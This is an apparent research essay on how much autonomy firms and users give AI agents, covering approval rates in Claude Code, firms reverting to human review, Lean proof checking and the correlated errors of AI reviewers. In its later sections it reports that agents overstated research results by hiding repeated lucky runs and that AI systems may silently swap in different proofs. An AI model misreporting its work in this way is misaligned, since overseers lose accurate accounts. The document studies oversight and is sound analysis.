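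RATP also wanted to run trains every 85 seconds instead of every 105, nearly a quarter more trains an hour, and to add trains at short notice without finding drivers. Driverless lines also keep running during strikes. When Paris transport workers walked out over pensions in December 2019, Lines 1 and 14, the two driverless lines, ran normally while most of the network shut down. Unions can delay automation, but their strikes can also give managers a reason to want it. RATP avoided a fight over Line 1 by promising to find the drivers other work.

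AT&T had a similar problem with old systems and took nearly a century to replace its telephone operators with automatic switches. Feigenbaum and Gross found that connecting calls was tied to almost everything else the company did, so AT&T first had to adapt the business and the technology to each other. Even then, automatic switching was profitable only in larger markets.

Other metros have automated the driving but kept an employee on the train. Trains on London's Victoria line have driven themselves between stations since the line opened in 1968, but an operator still sits in the cab, works the doors and starts the train. On the Docklands Light Railway, also in London, an attendant travels among the passengers and can drive if the system fails. London's deep tunnels are so narrow that passengers on a stranded train can't step out onto a walkway, which makes an employee aboard more useful.

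On unattended metro lines, which need no staff on board, a few people in a control room supervise many trains. When Copenhagen's metro had two lines and 34 trains, two controllers typically watched them, while other staff handled power and passenger information. The city also employs stewards who move around the system. Researchers at Imperial College London (Cohen, Barron and colleagues, 2015) estimated that unattended lines need 30% to 70% fewer staff. The range is wide partly because some cities spend what they save on drivers' wages on station staff.

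### Steps and plateaus

The ratings below are rough judgements, but they help to explain why similar pressure to save wages had such different results.

| | Control of surroundings | Cost of rebuilding | Cost of a stoppage | Union power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elevators | High | Moderate | Low | Moderate | Full autonomy, after decades |
| Car assembly | High, except for awkward parts | High | High | Strong | Partial automation |
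| Refineries | High, except at start-up | Moderate | Very high | Moderate | Human on the loop |
| Surface mines | High | High for small mines | Moderate | Varies | Full autonomy at some large mines |
| Metros | High with platform doors | Very high | High | Strong | Full autonomy, mostly on new lines |

Control of the surroundings seems necessary but not sufficient for full autonomy. A refinery controls its materials better than a mine does, yet it keeps its operators because they cost little compared with a shutdown. In a mine, by contrast, the other trucks can usually keep working when one breaks down.

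The pressure to save wages was fairly steady, but automation came in steps. Paris Line 1 kept its drivers for 111 years, then replaced them over about a year. Whole industries change more gradually because their sites automate at different times, usually when an owner builds something new or has to replace worn-out equipment. A long period without change is therefore poor evidence that an arrangement is a stable equilibrium. Manhattan's elevator operators looked secure in 1936, but most had lost their jobs by 1963. The refinery operator's job looks more secure, since cheaper software would barely change the economic case for employing one.

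These cases probably make full autonomy look more common than it is. People who write about automation often cite the elevator operator because Bessen's list of 271 occupations contains no other example. FANUC's unstaffed factory serves as advertising for the company's robots. Companies seldom announce that they have switched off a failed system, and GM's and Tesla's failures are famous mainly because both companies were too prominent to hide them. Owners also tend to start with their most suitable sites, such as large mines in high-wage regions, so early results overstate what the next mine would gain.

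A firm that deploys AI agents can control their surroundings too. An online shop could replace free-form emails with a refund form that requires an order number, a photograph and one of six reasons. This limits the situations an agent has to handle, roughly as platform doors do for a driverless train. Rebuilding a form takes a week instead of five years, so plateaus caused by old equipment should be much shorter in office work. Plateaus like the refinery's could last longer, but only in jobs where one person's pay is tiny compared with the loss that person might prevent.

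## How much autonomy people and firms give AI agents

Most workplaces don't have AI agents yet. About a quarter of American businesses use any AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026, though the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup found in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) that 53% of American employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting that AI had any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

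Most of this use is probably assistance. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed records of Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other computer work. Only 17.3% of people who used ChatGPT or Codex through an employer's account had used Codex in the four weeks to mid-June 2026, compared with fewer than 1% of those with personal accounts.

Programmers are the main exception. The companies that sell them agents can see how long each agent runs and when its user steps in, so programming provides the best evidence of how much people let agents do alone.

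### Anthropic's study of its own agents

For its February 2026 study, Anthropic could follow whole sessions of Claude Code, its agent for programmers. On its public API, which other companies use to build agents on Anthropic's models, it could see only single actions, such as running a command or sending a message. It randomly sampled 998,481 of these actions. To protect customers' privacy, Anthropic had its own AI, Claude, read and label the records.

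A turn in Claude Code is a stretch of work between contacts with the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It rose steadily and didn't jump when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks the increase partly reflects growing trust and more ambitious tasks.

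After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests this was because the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work. If so, the figure can change without any individual user becoming more cautious or more trusting.

New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary.

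Other explanations are possible. The approval figures cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted more autonomy from the start. They may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. An interruption doesn't always mean the user caught a mistake. In about a third of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much.

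Among the actions sampled from other companies' agents, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. The 73% is an upper bound, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Human involvement was lower for the most complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest (87%), perhaps because people don't want to approve hundreds of steps one by one.

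Because so few actions are irreversible, firms may be able to save reviewers' time by having them approve only those. If a firm's agents took 1,000 actions a day at that rate, a person would review eight and the rest would go ahead. However, nearly half of the sampled actions were in software engineering, where people can usually test and reverse a change. Customer service, sales and finance each made up only a few percent, and an agent that mostly writes to customers would take far more irreversible actions. The sample also covers only one supplier's models, and some of its riskiest actions were probably tests.

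### Longer runs and more agents per person

Researchers outside Anthropic have found similar run lengths. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions, most of them with Claude Code, from open-source programmers who had agreed to publish their records. The median Claude Code turn lasted about 20 seconds, and one in a thousand lasted more than 55 minutes. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which used company records of Claude Code use in spring 2026, found that one in a thousand runs lasted more than 94 minutes.

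Some of that time was idle. Jellyfish found one agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for automated tests to finish, and another that merely checked something every ten minutes. Jellyfish also reports that people were barely involved in 83% of the longest turns, but this is true almost by definition, because it defines a turn as a stretch of work between human inputs.

People have also started giving agents larger tasks. In December 2025, 2.1% of sampled Codex users with personal accounts made at least one request that would have taken an experienced person more than eight hours. By May 2026, 25.6% did. An AI model estimated these times, and OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) describes them as "directional rather than exact".

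The measure also rises when people use Codex more. If one request in 500 is that large, someone who makes 11 requests a month has about a 2% chance of making at least one, while someone who makes 150 has a 26% chance. More frequent use could therefore explain much of the increase even if the typical request had stayed the same.

Most people outside the AI companies still run few agents at once. In one week of June 2026, about two-thirds of Codex users with personal or employer accounts never had two agents working at the same time. At OpenAI, only 10.7% of users never did, and 28.6% had five or more running at once at some point. The heaviest 1% of users at OpenAI ran agents for a combined 71 hours or more in a day, equivalent to about three agents working around the clock. If those agents ran evenly through the day and night, some of their work must have gone unwatched while the user slept.

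OpenAI is unusual because its staff can use AI without limits, know the models well and get training in how to use them. Johnston and colleagues treat the company as a preview of what others may do once usage limits and a lack of knowledge or training no longer hold them back. OpenAI's customers can use much the same product, so the gap between them and OpenAI supports the argument that organisations adapt slowly. But once OpenAI's legal and recruiting departments began to adopt Codex seriously, the tool's share of their AI output rose from about 20% to 75% within a month. Old habits may therefore protect human work for less time than the slow start suggests.

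### Who makes the decisions

An agent can run for an hour and still leave the important choices to its user. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, using Claude to list the meaningful decisions in each session and judge who had made them. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. This is more like managing an employee than approving every action.

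People who knew the subject better delegated more. Claude took about five actions per prompt from a novice and about 12 per prompt from an expert. Expert sessions also reached verified success, such as passing tests, about twice as often as novice sessions. The users best able to judge the agent's work gave it the most autonomy, which is reassuring about oversight. But the study leaves out agents that run without a live user, and Anthropic says these account for a substantial share of activity.

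People may also have less influence over the big decisions than the 70% figure suggests. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a statistical analysis with Claude Code. Where the evidence allowed more than one reasonable choice, the researchers randomly assigned which option the agent would favour, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. If there were two options each time, analysts who ignored the agent would have matched it about half the time. The analysts may have seen no reason to argue about a choice between reasonable options, but the agent still strongly influenced decisions that were formally theirs.

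In ordinary chats, people have not moved steadily towards handing over whole tasks. Anthropic divides conversations with Claude into automation, in which the person delegates the task, and augmentation, in which the person and Claude work on it together. Automation had overtaken augmentation by 2025, at about 49% to 47%, but in November augmentation was ahead again, at 52% to 45%. PPC Land reports that augmentation reached 53% in February 2026. Product changes may explain part of the reversal. People who want to delegate may also have moved from the chatbot to agents such as Claude Code, so that collaborative work makes up a larger share of the remaining chats.

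The open-source programmers have clearly delegated more to agents over time. In February 2026, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the user kept in under 20% of sessions. That share has risen to over 50% in recent months. Programmers call this "vibe coding". Baumann and colleagues found that it introduced about one security vulnerability per 2,100 lines, compared with one per 8,300 when people wrote the code themselves. People may use vibe coding for different kinds of projects, so the method may not explain the whole difference.

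Vibe coding also used more computing, typically costing $2.71 per 100 lines kept, compared with $0.92 for code that people and agents wrote together. A programmer paid $90 an hour earns the $1.79 difference in 72 seconds, so vibe coding is cheaper overall if it saves more than 72 seconds of the programmer's time per 100 lines. It isn't clear that it does, because people put more effort into writing prompts when the agent wrote all the code.

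The programmers interrupted their agents in 4.5% of turns and objected to the result in another 46%, for instance by pointing out an error. They corrected agents about as often when the agent wrote all the code. The agents asked for clarification in about 3% of turns. In Anthropic's February study, by contrast, Claude Code stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. If the newer figures are more typical, oversight depends heavily on users noticing problems for themselves.

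### Firms that pulled back

Some firms have become more reluctant to let AI agents act without human review. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat about whether firms let agents change live software based on automated tests alone. Among respondents whose firms deploy autonomous agents, the share whose firms already allowed some such changes or were building systems to allow them within a year fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August.

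The 56% consists of 32% who already allowed such changes for certain low-risk agents or tasks and 24% who were working towards it. The share who expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%. Past failures may be one reason. Among firms that test agents before release, 61% said an agent or AI feature had passed its tests and then caused a failure that customers noticed. The break-in at Hugging Face in July may also have made firms more cautious, but the survey doesn't establish a cause.

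The drop is weak evidence of a general retreat. The August survey had 140 respondents, of whom about 118 worked at firms with autonomous agents. If July's sample was about as large, the true fall could be anywhere between 7 and 31 percentage points, given sampling error alone. The samples also weren't random, since each was a different group of volunteers from VentureBeat's readers and panel members. More of August's respondents had the final say on buying AI, though the share also fell within that group, from 88% to 61%. A firm can change its plans in a month much more easily than its systems, so the drop probably reflects a change in plans more than in practice.

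Customer service offers clearer examples, because some companies cut staff and then changed course. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in early 2024 that its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of customer chats and doing the work of 700 people. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much attention to cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people again so customers could always reach a person. Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 jobs because a voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The staff union said calls were increasing, and in August the bank apologised and offered the workers their jobs back.

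Both companies had underestimated the cost of an error or overestimated how much work the software could finish, but neither went back to having a person approve each answer. Klarna kept its assistant and said by late 2025 that it was doing the work of 853 people. The new employees took the customers whom the software served badly. Klarna's customer service was thus partly automated, and most chats still went ahead without human review.

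Reversals also attract more attention than replacements that last. Salesforce, an American software company, said in September 2025 that it had cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 with the help of AI agents, and it hasn't announced a comparable reversal.

### Approval by habit

Even where people still approve an agent's actions, they may not read what they approve. In March 2026, when Claude Code asked by default before running commands or modifying files, users approved 93% of the requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%. Most commands are harmless, so approving nearly all of them may be correct. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code submitted for approval. They seem to consider a whole plan more carefully than one of many separate actions,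 which supports grouping actions for review.

Anthropic also tested whether people notice danger by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic was about to replace manual approval with its own product. Still, the lower refusal rate later in sessions fits the older research on people who watch for rare errors.

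A rate that low makes review less valuable. Suppose a programmer who earns $90 an hour spends ten seconds reviewing each command, which costs 25 cents, and one command in 10,000 is dangerous. If the programmer catches 70% of the dangerous commands, review is worth the money when a dangerous command would cost more than about $3,600. If the programmer catches 13.6%, the threshold is about $18,400, and at 5% it is $50,000.

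*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that an agent has more autonomy in practice than its settings indicate if approvals are a formality. It recommends that firms record how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal, and that firms test reviewers with planted errors. By that standard, much of what Anthropic's February figures describe as "human in the loop" may have been closer to full autonomy.

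### Users moved first, then the default

Many users had stopped approving actions while manual approval was still the default. By summer 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. About 62% of users had at some point either switched the checks off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Users did this without pressure from a rival firm, and each saved a little time and attention, much as Gwern predicted in the argument about tools and agents.

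Anthropic then made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, starting August 14. In this mode, software checks each action and blocks those it classifies as risky. In October, the company announced that it would extend this to most of its other Claude apps. Users can still choose manual approval, and an administrator can make it the default for everyone at their company.

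The new default matters most for people who would never have changed the setting. About 80% of new users' sessions included some manual approval under the old default, and that share could now fall close to zero without any of those users deciding to trust the agent more. Future figures on automatic approval will therefore be a poorer guide to what users want. Suppliers also have a commercial interest in automatic approval. Anthropic says that business customers who use auto mode finish about 25% more pieces of code, though those customers may have been more productive anyway.

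Some products don't let users choose how much autonomy to give an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which compares 30 agents, found that chat assistants usually wait for the user after each set of actions, while agents that operate a web browser leave little chance to intervene. Two of the browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, gave users no way to take part once a task had begun. Someone who books a trip with such an agent can't switch from approving its actions to monitoring them, because the designer has ruled out both.

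The evidence shows that programmers are giving up approval of each action an agent takes, but they still oversee agents by choosing most of the goals and objecting to nearly half of the results. "Monitoring" may be too strong a word for this, since few of the records show whether anyone was watching while the agent worked. Much of the oversight is inspection afterwards, which suits code because people can test it and discard it before customers use it. It suits payments to suppliers less well, because a payment has already been made by the time anyone inspects it.

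Checking an agent's work afterwards is also too late to stop a command that deletes a live database. The approval request was a person's last chance to stop it, and by default software now makes that decision. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A company that wants to follow that advice will have to identify those changes in advance, because its programmers will no longer be asked to approve each command.

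## Whether machines can check the work of AI agents

The software that now approves most of Claude Code's commands costs much less than a programmer's time. If software could reliably judge finished work at a similarly low cost, firms would lose their main economic reason to pay human reviewers. In the model by Catalini and colleagues, more computing power makes work cheaper to automate but no cheaper to verify. More computing power now does make verification cheaper in mathematics, and to some extent in software. The model's claim still looks right for research, where the best AI models are poor at telling a good proposal from a bad one.

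### Proofs that a computer can check

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993. Two months into the review, a reviewer's question exposed a gap, and Wiles spent a year repairing it.

A proof assistant such as Lean does this kind of checking by computer. The author writes the theorem and its proof in Lean's programming language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions or something it has already checked. To prove that 2 + 2 = 4, for example, Lean can define each number as the one after the previous number, and addition by two rules. The first rule is that adding 0 to a number leaves it unchanged. The second is that adding the number after m gives the number after the result of adding m. Using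 the second rule twice and the first rule once turns 2 + 2 into the number after the number after 2, which is 4. The kernel rejects the proof if any step breaks a rule. It checks a proof with millions of steps in the same way, no matter who wrote it.

Writing such a proof is the hard part, because Lean needs all the steps that human readers skip. Mathematicians expected to spend years formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that dozens of Claude agents under one researcher, Tianyi Peng, finished in 11 days. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean, and the final proof uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. Peng sometimes told the agents what to do next, but according to Anthropic's technical account, people wrote no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the theorem.

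The company Axiom Math then took on the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The human proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles, some of which mathematicians had relied on for decades. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its staff directed dozens of agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Most of the problems they found in the published arguments were minor, such as typos, but Axiom had to resolve 34 "noteworthy deviations" from the published record.

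#### Checking the statement

Lean checks that a proof establishes a statement, but a person still has to confirm that the statement is the one the mathematicians meant. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Xena by Kevin Buzzard, who leads a human effort to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, gives an example. A two-line version of the theorem looks right but allows a, b and c to be 0, because Lean's natural numbers include 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false. Lean accepts it as well-formed, though nobody could prove it. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous, because Lean will then accept a proof of the wrong statement.

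How much people need to check depends on the length of the statement and its definitions, and hardly at all on the length of the proof. For Fermat's Last Theorem, one line was enough, and software confirmed that it matched the version in Lean's main library, which human experts check. If an agent misstates an intermediate theorem, the proof may stall, but the kernel will still reject a final theorem that doesn't follow. The classification is much harder to confirm because its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's agents had proved it.

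People also need to check what a Lean file proves before relying on it. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Buzzard writes that 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. For about 38 of these, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said it did. One paper presents a proof of a conjecture open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary, so Lean hasn't checked the main result.

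A Lean proof also doesn't show that the written proof accompanying it is correct. An AI system translating a flawed argument may replace it with a sound one without saying so, since it succeeds as soon as Lean accepts the result. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, give several examples and say that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to the written one. They also show that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result concerns all possible texts, and human translators face the same ambiguities. But a mismatch between the two proofs matters to anyone who wants to learn from the written argument or reuse part of it.

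The checker can have faults too. *The Lean Language Reference* (2026) records that in July 2026 Lean's developers fixed a flaw that could have made the kernel accept a proof of anything. A separately written checker didn't have that flaw but had a different one. The security company Trail of Bits later produced a fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by exploiting a mismatch outside the kernel. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) notes that Lean's list of the proof's assumptions included an extra one. Anthropic's proof uses only the three standard axioms. Inspecting that list and running a second checker are easy precautions that don't require a mathematician to read 13 million lines.

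### Software that passes its tests

Programmers usually check software by running it on examples and comparing the results with the right answers. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take 585 years, so programmers test a few cases and hope the function also works on the rest.

A proof can cover every case. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how a general-purpose AI system rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, passed its tests and then proved the new code correct for every possible input. Compression suits this method because its main requirement, that decompressing a compressed file must return the original, is easy to state exactly. It is much harder to state exactly what makes a refund page easy to use or a program easy to maintain.

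Much code that passes tests still fails these other standards. In a 2025 study of 18 tasks from large open-source projects, METR found that an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time. METR's reviewers judged none of the passing work ready to use. They estimated that fixing it would take 20 to 30 minutes, about a third of the time an experienced programmer needed for the whole task.

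METR followed this in March 2026 with *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, in which four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automated tests, even after METR adjusted for how often they rejected human-written changes that their projects had accepted. Some changes broke other code or didn't solve the problem, while others worked but didn't meet the project's standards. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their work after criticism. Newer agents may well do better, but confirming that would take more than automated tests.

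Tests are even weaker if the agent that wrote the program also writes them. Suppose a shop gives customers 30 days after delivery to ask for a refund, but the agent's program counts from the day of purchase. If the agent makes the same mistake in its tests, the program will pass them.

### Judging research

A laboratory cannot use a test to determine which of two proposed studies is worth doing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured how well AI systems make this judgement about AI safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals, then asked experienced researchers to score them, discuss their disagreements in pairs and score them again. They kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one scored clearly higher, using only scores that the researchers were confident about.

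The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree 77% of the time. Almost all the other models scored close to chance, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of agents. Being better at other work hadn't made them better judges of proposals. The test used only 92 pairs, so each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and the results are better evidence that models trail people than of how the models rank against each other.

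Human judgement is an unreliable standard in this field. Researchers agreed only 53% of the time before they talked, and the 77% applies to pairs chosen because opinion was clear. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the models used little computation and couldn't search the web. Models might do better with more computation and web access. Fable 5 scored 69% when the two proposals answered different questions, perhaps because models give too much weight to how closely a proposal fits the question when both answer the same one.

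Agents' own accounts of their research can't replace a reviewer. Epoch AI gave Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and asked them to invent a better way to train AI models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) compares the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5's method didn't help.

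The write-ups gave a better impression. Both agents had repeated almost identical training runs and benefited from lucky results. Sol didn't mention this in its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned it only in passing. Repeated runs can make a useless method look good. If its score varies randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the true level. Both agents also played down how much their methods owed to earlier work. Owen and Bye concluded that a person would have to check all of an agent's research carefully, which removes part of the saving from using one.

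This was a single research task. Software could solve part of the problem by recording every training run, so that an agent couldn't leave out the unsuccessful ones. But the record wouldn't show whether the idea was original or worth pursuing.

### Why AI reviewers may share the same errors

When exact rules and tests can't check an agent's work, a firm can have another AI system review it. Catalini and colleagues call this a "tempting shortcut" that creates false confidence, because the reviewer and the agent have the same blind spots. Developers train their models on much of the same text and by similar methods, so the models may make the same errors.

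*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim, Garg and colleagues, measured part of this overlap in more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that chose wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. More accurate models tended to have more similar errors, even when different companies had made them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel, Strüber and colleagues, found that AI judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own.

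Suppose an AI reviewer misses 10% of an agent's errors. If three such reviewers missed errors independently, all three would miss one error in 1,000. But if half of each reviewer's misses came from a blind spot they share, the three together would still miss about 5% of errors, or 50 times as many, and adding a fourth reviewer with the same blind spot would hardly help.

The studies by Kim, Goel and their co-authors tested models from 2025 or earlier, mostly on questions with known answers. A model may recognise a mistake in someone else's work that it would make itself, so an agent and its reviewer could share fewer errors than these studies suggest. Human reviewers share blind spots too. A firm can also reduce shared errors by giving the reviewer different information. If an agent that pays suppliers accepts a convincing letter about new bank details, an AI reviewer that reads the same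 letter may accept it too. A simple program that compares the account holder's name with the bank's records would be unlikely to make the same mistake, because it doesn't rely on the letter. Lean's kernel is effective for a similar reason, since it applies fixed rules and was not trained on the same text as the agents.

### What a cheap check does to human review

Let m be the share of errors that an automated check stops before a person sees them, and d′ the share of the remaining errors that the person catches. Human review then pays while

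p × (1 − m) × d′ × L > c + k

In the supplier-payment example, the agent errs once in 1,000 payments, each error costs $50,000, and a review costs $5. A reviewer who catches 70% of errors saves an average of $35 per payment. If software first stops 80% of the errors, the reviewer saves only $7, which still justifies the $5 review. If it stops 90%, the reviewer saves $3.50 and the firm drops the review. The break-even point is about 86%, so software can replace the reviewer even if it is far from perfect.

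That figure assumes the reviewer catches the same share of the remaining errors as of the original ones. If the software removes the obvious errors and the reviewer catches only half of the rest, the reviewer is worth paying only until the software catches 80% of errors. If the reviewer catches everything the software misses, that threshold rises to 90%. The threshold therefore depends on how much the errors the reviewer misses overlap with those the software misses, and a firm can't learn that by testing each alone.

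Most automated checks also raise false alarms, so a firm may use them to choose what a person reviews. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 payments contain errors, and software flags 2,000 payments, including 90 of those 100.

| | Payments reviewed by a person | Cost of review | Errors that get through | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviews everything | 100,000 | $500,000 | 30 | $2.00 million |
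| A person reviews flagged payments | 2,000 | $10,000 | 37 | $1.86 million |

The firm saves $140,000, less the cost of the software, even though seven more errors get through. The reviewer might also catch more than 70% of the errors, since errors are no longer rare among the payments that need review. At 80%, 28 errors would get through. The firm could also block every flagged payment without review. Only ten errors would then get through, but the firm would stop 1,910 valid payments. Blocking them all is cheaper than having a person review them unless each wrongly stopped payment costs the firm more than about $710.

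### Which jobs lose human review first

Human review should disappear first where software can check the result against a record or an exact rule. Examples include matching invoices to orders and deliveries, copying data from forms, and rewriting an old program in a new language, where the new program's output can be compared with the old one's. A referee may stop checking a mathematical proof line by line, but will still have to confirm that the theorem is stated correctly and decide whether it is interesting.

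Routine software changes should follow more slowly. Tests can catch many faults, and programmers can reverse most changes, so a firm may reserve human review for changes that affect security or customers' data. Open-source maintainers have more reason to keep reviewing changes because they will have to work with badly organised code for years.

Contracts, hiring and medical advice will become fully autonomous later than work that machines can check easily, because errors may take years to appear and the most obvious automated check is another AI system with some of the same blind spots. A firm can still drop its human reviewers if someone else bears the loss, so poor automated checking protects their jobs only where mistakes are expensive for the employer.

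Judging by *TASTE*, research planning looks like the safest of these jobs, but a laboratory doesn't always need to choose between two proposals. If having agents carry out both studies costs less than having researchers meet to discuss them, the laboratory can skip the meeting. People would then need to check twice as many results, and Owen and Bye's experience suggests that they shouldn't rely on the agents' summaries.
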